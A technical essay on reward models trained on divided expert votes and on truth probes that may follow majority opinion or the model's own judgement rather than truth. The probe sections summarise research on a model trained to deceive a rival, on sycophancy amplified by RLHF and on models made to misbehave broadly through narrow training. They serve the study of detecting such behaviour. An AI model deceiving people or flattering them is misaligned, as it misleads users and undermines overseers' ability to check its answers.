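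Reasoning models also make mistakes on questions of legal logic. *Too Fast, Too Shallow* (2026) tested 19 models on constitutional reasoning, and fewer than 70% of their labels were correct. Logically irrelevant features of the arguments often swayed the models. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, GPT 5.4 forecast cases at the European Court of Human Rights, and human graders judged its legal reasoning more strictly than AI graders did. A detector trained on the AI grades would probably be more lenient than the humans.

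On contested questions, a model may give a reasonable average answer but still be a poor source of soft labels. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared models with people on 25 questions about what is reasonable in law. The average answers were often close, but the models' answers varied less and tended to favour governments and corporations. On a question about detaining immigrants, a randomly chosen model gave a higher rating than a randomly chosen person about 94% of the time. Asking more models would not recover the range of human opinion if they all favour the same side.

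*The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) found that language models' judgements were closer to lay intuitions than to legal doctrine. When judging negligence, for example, the models gave more weight to social norms than to economic considerations. A developer might want a detector for misleading consumer warnings to follow lay intuitions, but not one that checks legal advice, because a doctrine that surprises most people may still be the law.

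Some developers use a model's own verdict as the target. *Understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes* describes probes that predict which way a model is leaning partway through its reasoning about a court case. To get the labels, the researchers stopped the model early and recorded its verdict. One type of probe worked well even on highly ambiguous cases, because its target was the model's leaning, which exists whether or not the law favours either side.

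## Training a reward model on divided judgements

When a reward model learns from comparisons, a split vote can affect only the gap between the scores of two AI answers. Suppose answer A says that an insurance policy covers a claim, answer B says that it does not, and three of five lawyers prefer A. The gap the model learns depends on whether the developer keeps all five votes or replaces them with the majority's choice.

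### The best gap for a split vote

Developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the gap $d = r_A - r_B$ into the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers A:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

If a share $q$ of the voters preferred A, the training loss for the pair is

$$L(d) = -[\,q \ln \sigma(d) + (1-q)\ln(1-\sigma(d))\,]$$

This is the cross-entropy loss for soft labels, applied to a gap instead of a single score. Its slope is $\sigma(d) - q$, so the loss is lowest where $\sigma(d) = q$, which means

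$$d = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

For a 3–2 split, the best gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A majority label sets $q$ to 1. The slope is then negative at every gap, so training keeps widening the gap until the run ends or something else, such as a penalty on large weights, limits it.

| Votes for A and B | Best gap using all votes | Best gap using the majority label |
|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 0.41 | No limit |
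| 4–1 | 1.39 | No limit |
| 5–0 | No limit | No limit |

*A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar result for a whole set of answers. Suppose each answer has a fixed attractiveness, and people choose between two answers in proportion to it. If A's attractiveness is 3 and B's is 2, people choose A 60% of the time. With enough comparisons, the best score for each answer is the logarithm of its attractiveness, plus a constant.

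The model also makes an assumption about why people disagree. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) shows that one can derive the model by assuming that every answer has a single true value, that each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and that the differences between biases follow the same distribution for every pair. Under these assumptions, a 3–2 vote for A means that A is slightly better than B. But the lawyers may be divided over a clause that has only one right reading, in which case one of the answers is wrong.

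### Iced coffee and hot coffee

Five lawyers might split 3–2 between A and B because all of them are unsure, and each would choose A about 60% of the time if asked repeatedly. Or three might always choose A and two always choose B. The expected votes are the same, so the best reward gap between A and B is 0.41 in both cases.

Dumoulin and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simulation of two coffee drinkers, one who likes it iced and one who likes it hot. For each comparison, the program picks one of them at random, offers two coffees at random temperatures and records the choice, but not who made it. A model fitted to these choices learns to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither drinker enjoys, because each of them chooses it over the other's favourite.

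They found the same effect in a language model. One simulated annotator preferred short sentences and another preferred long ones, and a model trained on their pooled choices wrote many medium-length sentences. When a single simulated annotator liked both short and long sentences, the model learned to write both. The medium-length sentences therefore resulted from treating two annotators as one, not from the variety in their preferences.

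Something similar can happen to the lawyers. Add an answer C, which says that the policy may cover the claim. Three lawyers rank the answers A, C, B, and the other two rank them C, B, A. If every lawyer compares every pair, the wins are:

Answer A: 3 against C + 3 against B = 6  
Answer B: 2 against A + 0 against C = 2  
Answer C: 2 against A + 5 against B = 7

Ranking options by their total wins is called a Borda count, and *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that the Bradley-Terry optimum produces the same ranking. Here the best-fitting scores put C above A by about 0.31, which predicts that 58% of lawyers prefer C to A, but only 40% do. The formula for a single pair no longer holds because the three scores have to fit all three votes at once.

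More votes of the same kind wouldn't reveal the camps. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that comparisons of two answers cannot identify hidden types of annotator, and that rankings of at least three answers are necessary. Dumoulin and colleagues separated the coffee drinkers without knowing who had made which choice, but their approach failed for sentence length. If the developer has kept a record of which lawyer cast each vote, they can much more easily see that the same three people always vote together.

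### Divided pairs that look decided

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether real reward models give smaller score gaps to pairs that divide people. They used two datasets of paired chatbot answers, MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs on which everyone's preference was slight or absent.

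The researchers read samples of the divided pairs to find out why people disagreed. A pair could have several causes:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in poems | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Most of these disagreements are about style, so they are weak evidence of how often lawyers or doctors disagree about substance. But they do show that a dissenting vote is often more than a careless mistake.

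Zhang and colleagues then trained Bradley-Terry models on either majority labels or all the individual votes. In both cases, the reward gaps on divided pairs were similar to those on agreed pairs. When they used small gaps to identify divisive pairs, the models trained on all votes had an AUROC of 0.438 on MultiPref and 0.489 on HelpSteer2, slightly worse than guessing. This may be partly because pairs that most people called a tie also tend to have small gaps.

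According to the derivation, keeping all the votes should shrink the gaps on divided pairs and leave them large on unanimous ones, but the gaps shrank on both. On MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed, the average probability that the model gave to its preferred answer fell from 0.79 to 0.67.

A reward model can give divided and unanimous pairs the same score gap even when the loss function is not at fault and the model uses every vote correctly. The derivation lets each pair have its own gap, but a reward model has to predict scores for answers it has never seen. Sun and colleagues note in their analysis of the Bradley-Terry model that a typical answer appears in only one comparison, so the model must estimate its score from features it shares with other answers. Suppose the longer answer wins 5–0 in half of the pairs and 3–2 in the other half, and the model can detect nothing that distinguishes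 the two kinds. Its best prediction for every pair is then an 80% chance that a voter prefers the longer answer, which corresponds to a gap of 1.39.

This explanation fits the results of Borgohain and Mariathas, who failed to predict from the text which medical answers would divide physicians. It also suggests that a developer should check the gaps on new pairs, because a model can reproduce the votes in its training data without learning what divides people.

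In Zhang and colleagues' tests, language models acting as judges were about as decisive on pairs that divided the annotators as on pairs where they agreed. One judge picked a winner on 73.1% of the agreed MultiPref pairs and 73.8% of the divided ones. On divided pairs where one answer complied with a request and the other refused, the judge preferred the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%.

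### Predicting a distribution of scores

A reward model can also predict a range of scores for each answer. The simplest version predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and treats each person's score as a draw from the corresponding bell curve. The probability that someone prefers A is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a value. A wide spread now allows a large difference in means to coexist with a close vote.

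But votes on pairs cannot determine the spread, because multiplying every mean and standard deviation by ten leaves all the probabilities unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) solves this by adding yes-or-no labels for whether an individual answer clears a low bar and whether it clears a high one. If 84% of people think an answer clears the low bar and 16% think it clears the high one, its mean lies midway between the bars and its standard deviation is half the distance between them. If the figures are 98% and 2%, the mean is the same but the standard deviation is about a quarter of that distance.

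The researchers took the extra labels from other reward models and language-model judges. They computed one score per answer and checked it against both bars. The spread may therefore partly reflect how hard it is to predict a judge's score from the text, rather than how much people disagree.

A bell curve also has only one peak. Suppose three lawyers rate an answer 4 out of 4 and two rate it 0. The curve peaks at the mean, 2.4, a rating that nobody gave. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) avoids this by predicting a probability for each possible score, which allows several peaks. Zhang and colleagues tried a similar model on HelpSteer2's five-point ratings. That model's AUROC for finding divisive pairs was 0.648, compared with 0.582 for their best bell-curve model.

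#### A diffusion reward model

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, borrow a technique from image generators. Their system has a language model, which stays unchanged, and a small added network. During training, a program takes a known rating $r_0$ and mixes it with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$r_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, r_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ sets how much of the rating remains after noise is added. The small network takes the noisy rating, the noise level and the language model's activations for the question and answer, and learns to predict the noise. To score a new answer, it starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise in ten steps, which leaves one score. Each run starts from different noise, so 32 runs give 32 scores, and their distribution can have any number of peaks.

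Wang and colleagues compared these scores with repeated human ratings in HelpSteer2. They measured how far, on average, the predicted ratings would have to move to match the human ones. For helpfulness the distance was 0.80 points on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.03 for a baseline that gave every answer the same overall distribution of ratings. For correctness the distances were 0.85 and 1.02, but the baseline was slightly better on two other measures of distance.

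The model also produced several peaks more often when people disagreed:

| Human helpfulness ratings | Share of predictions with several peaks |
|---|---|
| Differ by at most 1 point | 37.6% |
| Differ by at least 2 points | 55.5% |
| Include both low and high ratings | 63.2% |

A prediction with several peaks is a real but weak sign that people disagree about an answer. Ratings differed by at least two points on 43% of the answers. By Bayes' rule, the probability of such a difference rises only to about 53% when the prediction has several peaks. Where people nearly agreed, more than a third of the predictions still had several peaks.

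The training data may explain some of these false alarms. Each example supplied one target value per attribute, not several people's ratings of the same answer, so the model had to learn the spread from differences between similar examples. A second version learned only from comparisons, and the researchers used the same artificial margin between winner and loser for every pair, regardless of how close the vote was.

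#### Spread and correctness

A wide distribution of predicted ratings can mean that experts disagree, or that the reward model has seen too few similar answers to predict their ratings. In either case, the question may still have a right answer. If the distribution has two peaks, their heights estimate the share of experts who hold each view, not the probability that each view is right.

A narrow distribution of scores doesn't guarantee that they are correct either. In the example of the overruled rule, a model trained on labels from the four lawyers who had missed the new judgment could learn to give a wrong answer consistently high scores. Drawing more samples from that model would make the estimate more precise but no closer to the current law.

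Spread can still help identify unreliable scores. Wang and colleagues had their model pick the best of several answers to questions with checkable solutions, then discarded the 30% of picks it was least certain about. Accuracy on mathematics rose from 50.8% for all picks to 57.0% for those that remained, and the average gain over five subjects was 2.8 percentage points.

### A legal reward model that rewards abstention

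For some legal questions, a developer can choose a target that doesn't require deciding what the law is. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) train models to prefer answers that the supplied documents support, or abstention when the documents are insufficient.

The dataset started with 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, each with a reference answer and a supporting passage from a manual for judges. Each question had six sets of passages. Three included the supporting passage among nine distractors, and the other three left out that passage and everything else from the same part of the manual. Four language models answered each question from each set, which gave 2,400 answers.

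Another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, labelled each answer as an attempt or an abstention, and labelled the attempts for faithfulness to the passages, correctness and completeness. The researchers then used a fixed rule to turn these labels into preference pairs. If the supporting passage was missing, the rule ranked abstaining above answering. If it was present, the rule ranked answering above abstaining, and ranked two attempts by the first difference in faithfulness, correctness or completeness, in that order. Dropping ties left 1,220 pairs.

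They trained with direct preference optimisation, which applies the Bradley-Terry loss to a language model's own probabilities. An answer's score is, up to a constant factor, the logarithm of how much more probable the answer has become since training began. The trained model can then judge answers by how probable it finds them. The table shows how often Ministral-8B, a small open model, scored the preferred answer higher:

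| Training pairs | Accuracy on legal pairs |
|---|---|
| None | 59.3% |
| Original legal pairs | 61.9% |
| General pairs about using documents | 67.6% |
| Legal pairs with balanced lengths | 81.8% |
| General pairs and balanced legal pairs | 84.9% |

The original pairs were hard to learn from because a typical abstention had 11 or 12 tokens and a typical attempt about 100. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so short texts have an advantage regardless of content. Franzone and colleagues rewrote abstentions and rejected answers to make the lengths more similar, and accuracy rose sharply. But the test pairs were rewritten in the same way, so part of the gain may come from recognising the style of the rewrites.

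Tests on American law reduce this worry. On 500 yes-or-no questions about housing statutes, accuracy rose from 54.2% to 70.4%. The untrained model had almost always preferred "yes", and training largely removed that bias. On 117 bar exam questions, which require more legal reasoning, the improvement from 56.4% to 60.7% was well within the margin of error.

#### What the judges' agreement proves

Three more language models labelled all the answers independently. For four judges, the researchers used Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters:

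| Question for the judges | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the answer attempt the question? | 99.9% | 50.1% | 0.998 |
| Is it faithful to the passages? | 84.3% | 74.7% | 0.379 |
| Is it correct? | 94.2% | 74.7% | 0.771 |
| Is it complete? | 91.5% | 69.4% | 0.722 |

Kappa was lower for faithfulness than for correctness because the judges disagreed more often about faithfulness. Franzone and colleagues attribute the low kappa on faithfulness to lopsided labels, since 86% were "fully supported", but that can't explain the difference because chance agreement was the same for both.

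The researchers also rebuilt the pairs from the other judges' labels, and 91.7% kept the same winner. This figure is high largely because the easiest judgement, whether an answer attempted the question or abstained, had decided 957 of the 1,220 pairs, and 99.8% of those kept their winner. Of the 263 pairs decided by faithfulness, correctness or completeness, only about 164 (62%) kept their winner, and most of the others became ties.

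Near-perfect agreement on the first question shows that language models can recognise an abstention, which is usually obvious from the text, but not that abstaining was the right choice. That part of the label comes from the researchers' rule and their assumption that the remaining passages lacked the information needed to answer the question.

One of their examples asks whether a court must excuse a juror who knows the accused. The passage says that the court may excuse a juror who cannot be impartial. The rule ranks "no" above "the passage is insufficient" because the passage states no such duty. A cautious lawyer might choose the second answer, because a duty could appear elsewhere in the law. All four judges could agree that the first answer attempts the question and the second abstains, even if none of them had considered this objection.

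No legal expert checked the judges' labels, and Franzone and colleagues acknowledge that agreement among models does not replace such a check. Agreement on correctness has a firmer basis, because the judges compared each answer with an expert's reference. But correctness decided the preference in only 4 of the 156 pairs in the final test set, so the headline accuracy mostly measures whether the model correctly prefers answering or abstaining.

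### Optimising a language model against the score

Small gaps can have large effects once a developer uses the scores to train another language model. With the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, the ideal result of training is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is the original probability of answer $y$, $r(y)$ is its score and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model is equally likely to give answers A and B, and the reward model has learned the gap of 0.41 that matches the lawyers' 3–2 vote:

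| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Odds of A against B | How often the trained model gives A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 1.5² = 2.25 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 1.5¹⁰ = 58 | 98% |

With a weak penalty, nearly every user would be told that the policy covers the claim, although two of the five lawyers disagreed. The reward model recorded the vote exactly, so better soft labels would not have prevented this. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) warns that optimisation can similarly magnify errors in combining votes, even those that look minor in the reward model. A majority label makes the problem worse, because the gap is already too large before optimisation begins.

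It can be hard to predict which of the labellers' preferences optimisation will strengthen. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a case in which people usually prefer answers that agree with the user, yet those answers receive lower learned scores on average. This can happen when a few of them lose almost every comparison, because their very low scores can outweigh the slightly higher scores of the many that win narrowly.

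Fang and colleagues compared reward models trained on MultiPref's split votes. When the reward models only picked the best of several answers, those trained on soft labels, on majority labels and with the basic bell curve performed similarly. When the researchers used them for reinforcement learning, the majority-label and basic bell-curve versions soon began to reward worse answers, while the version with two extra labels per answer stayed stable. The researchers measured answer quality with a larger reward model, so the experiment shows which method best matches that model's single score, but not whether any method handles divided questions well.

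Wang and colleagues also trained a chatbot with their diffusion model. It scored 74.8 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, while chatbots trained with two ordinary reward models scored 71.5 and 73.6. The ordinary reward models differed from the diffusion model in more than how they treated disagreement, so it is unclear why its chatbot scored higher.

A developer can also lower an answer's score when its distribution is wide, an approach that *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) calls pessimism. Wang and colleagues subtracted 0.4 standard deviations from the mean when choosing among several answers, and their results improved by at most 0.38 points. On contested questions, this rule can change which kind of answer wins. Take the answer that three lawyers rated 4 and two rated 0, and compare it with a vague answer that all five rated 2:

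Firm answer: 2.4 − 0.4 × 1.96 = 1.62  
Vague answer: 2.0 − 0.4 × 0 = 2.00

The firm answer has the higher mean score, but the penalty gives the vague one the higher reward. That suits a developer who thinks the law leaves the question open and wants the AI system to say so. But if the clause has a right reading, the penalty teaches the system to avoid stating it whenever enough lawyers are mistaken.

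## Testing whether a probe follows truth or something that usually agrees with it

Suppose one developer trains a probe on the five lawyers' majority votes and calls the two labels "correct" and "error". A second developer uses the same statements, activations and votes, but calls the labels "accepted by most of the panel" and "rejected by most of the panel". Both developers get the same probe, with identical weights, because the names of the labels don't change the numbers used to fit it.

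Even perfectly accurate labels can't show whether a probe follows truth or majority opinion if most lawyers accept each true statement in the dataset and reject each false one. Testing the probe on more statements of the same kind wouldn't help. Only statements on which truth and majority opinion conflict can show which one the probe follows, because the two rank those statements in opposite orders.

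### The vault and the camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described an early version of this worry in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. A developer trains a "reporter", which reads the system's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can label the training examples only when the camera shows them what happened.

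Two different reporters would do perfectly on such examples. One reports what the system's internal state indicates about the diamond, and the other predicts what a person watching the camera would say. Their answers differ when a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the lens, and nobody labelled an example like that correctly. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe the main challenge in this research as finding patterns in activations that still hold where people cannot check the answers.

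Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) raised a similar objection to truth probes in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. A probe that separates true statements from false ones may have learned to detect what is commonly believed instead of what is true, since common belief is usually right about the simple facts in such data sets. The paper also reported that probes trained on plain statements failed on negated ones.

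Bao and colleagues reply that the failure on negation came from the language models, not the probes. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations, counting any AUROC above 0.5 as success. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B but succeeded on all six with the much more capable Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. This result addresses the objection about negation, but a probe for common belief would pass the same test, because people who commonly believe a statement also commonly disbelieve its negation.

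### Two AUROCs that sum to one

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a simple game to study what it calls *perfect aliasing*, when candidate targets agree on all the training data. A prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival. The true bit and the prescribed answer are always equal on ally trials and always opposite on rival trials, so fitting a probe to one using only ally trials is the same calculation as fitting it to the other.

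Swapping the two labels turns every pair that the scores rank correctly into a wrongly ranked one, and the reverse. If the scores have an AUROC of $a$ against one target, they must therefore have $1 - a$ against its opposite:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}} + \text{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed answer}} = 1$$

The same holds for truth and expert opinion on conflict cases. Suppose a probe gives higher scores to statements that look correct. Two true statements that most experts reject score 0.3 and 0.6, and two false statements that most experts accept score 0.5 and 0.8:

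True statement above false: only 0.6 > 0.5, which is 1 pair of 4  
AUROC for truth: 0.25  
AUROC for majority opinion: 0.75

These two results are the same measurement, so a developer who reports only the first may wrongly conclude that the probe has found nothing.

Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B until it answered falsely on every rival trial. At the last layer, probes fitted on ally trials had an average AUROC on rival trials of 0.994 for the prescribed answer and 0.006 for the truth. The low score for truth therefore doesn't show that the model had lost the secret bit.

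When two targets always agree in the training data, a probe may follow either one. In two other models, which gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, the probes fitted on ally trials scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth. In another test, Jayabahu applied two probes to one prompt, one fitted on that prompt's own ally trials and the other on a different prompt's. Both were perfectly accurate on held-out ally trials, but they scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials. A probe can therefore be perfect on ordinary test items and get almost any score on conflict cases.

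### Adding conflict cases to training

Jayabahu also fitted probes on ally and rival trials together, using the true bit as the label. In the Gemma model that deceived every rival, these probes ranked the rival trials perfectly, so the bit was still recoverable from the activations. Training on both kinds of trial used about twice as many examples, and Jayabahu did not compare the probes using equal numbers, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the conflict cases. However, extra ally trials would still have had identical labels for both targets.

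The prompt states the bit, so these probes may simply detect the bit copied from the prompt. In a harder version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. Probes fitted on the harder game again ranked rival trials perfectly in the deeper layers. But a direction taken from the easier game had an AUROC as low as 0.282 on the harder one, so separating truth from one alias in one task does not produce a probe for truth in general.

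With expert labels, the developer also needs a source outside the panel to label cases where truth and majority opinion differ. If the gold label is the panel's majority vote, it matches majority opinion on every item by definition. Adding thousands of contested statements labelled in the same way would not help distinguish a probe that follows truth from one that follows majority opinion.

Rearranging the labels can rule out some properties that usually agree with truth, with less effort. Bhandari and colleagues put the word "True" or "False" after each of a language model's answers and trained probes to predict whether the added word correctly described the answer. They paired right and wrong answers with each word equally often, using equal numbers of all four combinations, so the length of an answer alone cannot predict the label. Their non-linear probes, trained on one set of trivia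 questions, had AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.74 on two other sets and beat conventionally trained probes in five of six comparisons.

A non-linear probe could still combine length with the added word. If long answers are usually wrong, a long answer followed by "False" usually counts as a fit. The probe could use the model's own opinion of its answer in the same way, instead of correctness.

### Correctness and the model's own judgement

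Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, tested that last possibility. When a language model answers a question and then judges its own answer, its judgement usually agrees with the answer key. The conflict cases are correct answers that the model rejects and wrong answers that it endorses:

| Cell | Answer | Model's judgement of it |
|---|---|---|
| A | Correct | "Yes" |
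| B | Correct | "No" |
| C | Wrong | "Yes" |
| D | Wrong | "No" |

A probe for correctness should rank B above C, and a probe for the model's judgement should rank C above B.

Lu used 5,549 mathematics problems and 17,856 questions about which actor played a character in a film. Four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters each answered every question eight times. If a model gave at least one correct and one wrong answer to a question, Lu picked one of each and asked the model whether it believed each answer. Lu kept the pair only if the model gave either "yes" or "no" a probability of at least 70% for each answer. Lu took the activations from the last token of each answer, before asking for the judgement.

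With $\mu_A$ as the average activations in cell A, and so on, Lu defined three directions:

$$W_{\text{mixed}} = \mu_A - \mu_D$$

$$W_{\text{judgement}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\mu_A - \mu_B) + (\mu_C - \mu_D)\right]$$

$$W_{\text{correctness}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\mu_A - \mu_C) + (\mu_B - \mu_D)\right]$$

The second direction compares endorsed with rejected answers of the same correctness, and the third compares correct with wrong answers that received the same judgement. These two add up to the first, so a developer who trains only on clear cases, where the key and the model agree, gets a mixture of both.

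Lu also fitted the ordinary difference of class means between correct and wrong answers, ignoring the model's judgement. The table shows how each direction ranked the conflict cases in the other subject:

| Model | Fitted on → tested on | Ordinary direction, AUROC for judgement | $W_{\text{judgement}}$, AUROC for judgement | $W_{\text{correctness}}$, AUROC for correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Maths → films | 0.722 | 0.750 | 0.300 |
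| Qwen2.5-7B | Films → maths | 0.653 | 0.670 | 0.368 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Maths → films | 0.794 | 0.823 | 0.222 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Films → maths | 0.567 | 0.572 | 0.434 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Maths → films | 0.721 | 0.708 | 0.286 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Films → maths | 0.788 | 0.781 | 0.215 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Maths → films | 0.874 | 0.928 | 0.167 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Films → maths | 0.686 | 0.776 | 0.441 |

In all eight tests, the direction fitted on correctness alone followed the model's judgement. This is more worrying than if the two had always agreed in training, because Lu's training data included cases where they disagreed. For Qwen2.5-7B in mathematics, these made up 1,887 of the 4,614 answers (41%).

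The direction $W_{\text{correctness}}$ ranked the conflict cases backwards in all eight tests. It did the same when Lu applied it to two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and TruthfulQA, with AUROCs between 0.206 and 0.487. Within a single subject, it worked only for Llama-3.1-8B in mathematics (0.693). The results between mathematics and films changed little when Lu controlled for the length and probability of the answers.

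These items are far from typical because Lu dropped every question that a model always got right or always got wrong, and every pair with a hesitant judgement. For OLMo-3-7B in mathematics, only 362 of 1,584 eligible pairs remained. Selecting confident judgements probably widens the difference between endorsed and rejected answers, while nothing similarly widens the difference between correct and wrong answers, although Lu found the main pattern with other confidence thresholds too. The judgements were also sometimes poor. In the final data, Llama-3.1-8B confidently rejected two-thirds of its own correct answers about films. The results therefore don't show how often an ordinary probe would be misled in everyday use.

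#### How a correctness direction can rank answers backwards

It seems odd that the direction from wrong answers to correct ones could rank correct answers lower. This can happen if correctness and judgement affect the activations in overlapping directions. Suppose that being correct moves the activations one unit along the correctness direction, and being wrong moves them one unit the other way. Endorsement and rejection move them two units along another direction, which has a cosine of 0.6 with the first, so 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 of those units count towards the correctness score:

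| Cell | From correctness | From judgement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct, endorsed | +1 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| B: correct, rejected | +1 | −1.2 | −0.2 |
| C: wrong, endorsed | −1 | +1.2 | 0.2 |
| D: wrong, rejected | −1 | −1.2 | −2.2 |

The score is higher for C than for B, but it still contains information about correctness. Among answers the model endorses, the correct ones score 2.2 and the wrong ones 0.2. This comparison matters more to someone who sees only endorsed answers.

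In Lu's supplementary regression on all four cells, the transferred $W_{\text{correctness}}$ scores rose with correctness in all eight tests (coefficients from 0.10 to 0.23), but they rose more with the model's judgement (0.35 to 0.69). A better classifier might discount the overlap between the two. Lu tested only differences between averages, so logistic regression or a non-linear probe might not fail in the same way.

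### What activations add to the model's answers

If a probe only repeated the model's own judgement, it would be useless when the model is confidently wrong. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) found that probes do more than this. It compared probes with the yes-or-no verdicts of 15 models on the same claims, after adjusting the verdicts so that they accepted as many claims as the probes did. Two models' verdicts both accepted 13.3% of the false claims, while two models' probes both accepted 9.1%. On TruthfulQA, whose false answers reflect popular misconceptions, the rates were 21.0% for verdicts and 10.2% for probes.

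This is evidence against the strongest version of the "commonly believed" objection, since a probe that followed popular belief should do badly on popular misconceptions. But the comparison favours the probes, because the researchers fitted them to labelled data and did not do the same for the models' verdicts. The result is also compatible with Lu's, because the probe in the example above scores wrong but endorsed answers much lower than correct and endorsed ones, even though it ranks the conflict cases backwards.

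*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added activations to a predictor that already used the models' outputs. On multiple-choice questions, this raised AUROC by 0.03 in one model and 0.06 in another, but the gain was less than 0.005 on a task about whether an identifier exists in a database. On that task, a predictor given only the identifier in the question reached an AUROC of 0.98 in one model, so a detector could do very well by memorising identifiers.

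A probe can also predict errors by recognising hard questions instead of wrong answers. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), activations from early in a model's reasoning added little to predicting errors across questions once the baseline included difficulty, but they still helped distinguish two answers to the same question. Lu's pairs avoid this problem because each contains a correct and a wrong answer to the same question.

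*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that activations improved predictions of correctness by about three percentage points or less. The paper suggests that the gain might be small because a model need not represent whether its answer matches the world, whereas the activations that produce a decision to refuse must encode that decision. For example, a model that has learned an outdated legal rule from thousands of documents may contain no trace of the new one.

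### When two models make the same mistake

A developer might check one model's probe against another's and treat agreement as evidence of truth. This works badly if both models make the same mistakes. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of false claims that two detectors accept, and $\rho$ the correlation between their errors. Gorbett and colleagues write the share that both accept as

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

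If one detector accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%, then with independent errors both would accept 0.5% of false claims. If their errors had a correlation of 0.28, the average the researchers found for one type of probe, both would accept 2.3%.

In this formula, the probes' advantage over the verdicts comes almost entirely from the first term, which fell from 9.3% to 5.4% of false claims. The second term hardly changed, from 4.0% to 3.7%. The probes made fewer errors, but those errors were at least as correlated. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but it reduced joint acceptance of false claims by only about one percentage point with one type of probe and not at all with the other.

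We can detect some shared errors without labels. If two detectors both accept "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72", they share at least one mistake. But if both reject the true statement and accept the false one, their verdicts are consistent. Gorbett and colleagues prove that unlabelled verdicts cannot show how often this happens, because swapping which statement is true would not change the verdicts. Two probes that have learned expert opinion would therefore look as consistent as two that have learned truth.

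### Claims that people used to believe

Refuted beliefs offer a way to separate truth from common belief. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) wrote false statements that historical figures would have accepted, such as the claim that light travels through a luminiferous aether, and false statements on the same topics that those figures would have rejected. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to speak as each figure and scored the statements with truth probes.

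On a scale where ordinary false statements average 0 and ordinary true ones average 1, falsehoods that people once believed scored 0.43. Statements that people believed then and that are still true scored 0.86. Role-play training had raised the falsehoods' scores by only 0.05, so even when a model generated fluent arguments for the aether, its activations still distinguished claims about the aether from accepted facts.

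A score of 0.43 is high for a false statement, but past belief may not explain it, because falsehoods that the historical figures would have rejected had similar scores. The researchers also fitted a direction that separates the two kinds of falsehood. Its cosine with the truth direction was −0.003, about what one would expect if the two were unrelated. The truth probe was therefore not simply detecting claims that the historical figure would endorse.

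However, modern scientists also reject the aether. These statements separate truth from past opinion but not from present-day opinion. A probe that had learned "accepted by experts today" would therefore pass this test.

Another experiment suggests that such probes partly measure how a model treats a claim. The researchers trained models on a narrow set of harmful examples, which made the models misbehave more broadly. This training changed the Llama model's activations, and the probe's scores for false claims that denied or excused historical atrocities rose by 0.28, even though the researchers had retrained the probe on ordinary true and false statements.

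### Transfer to medical questions

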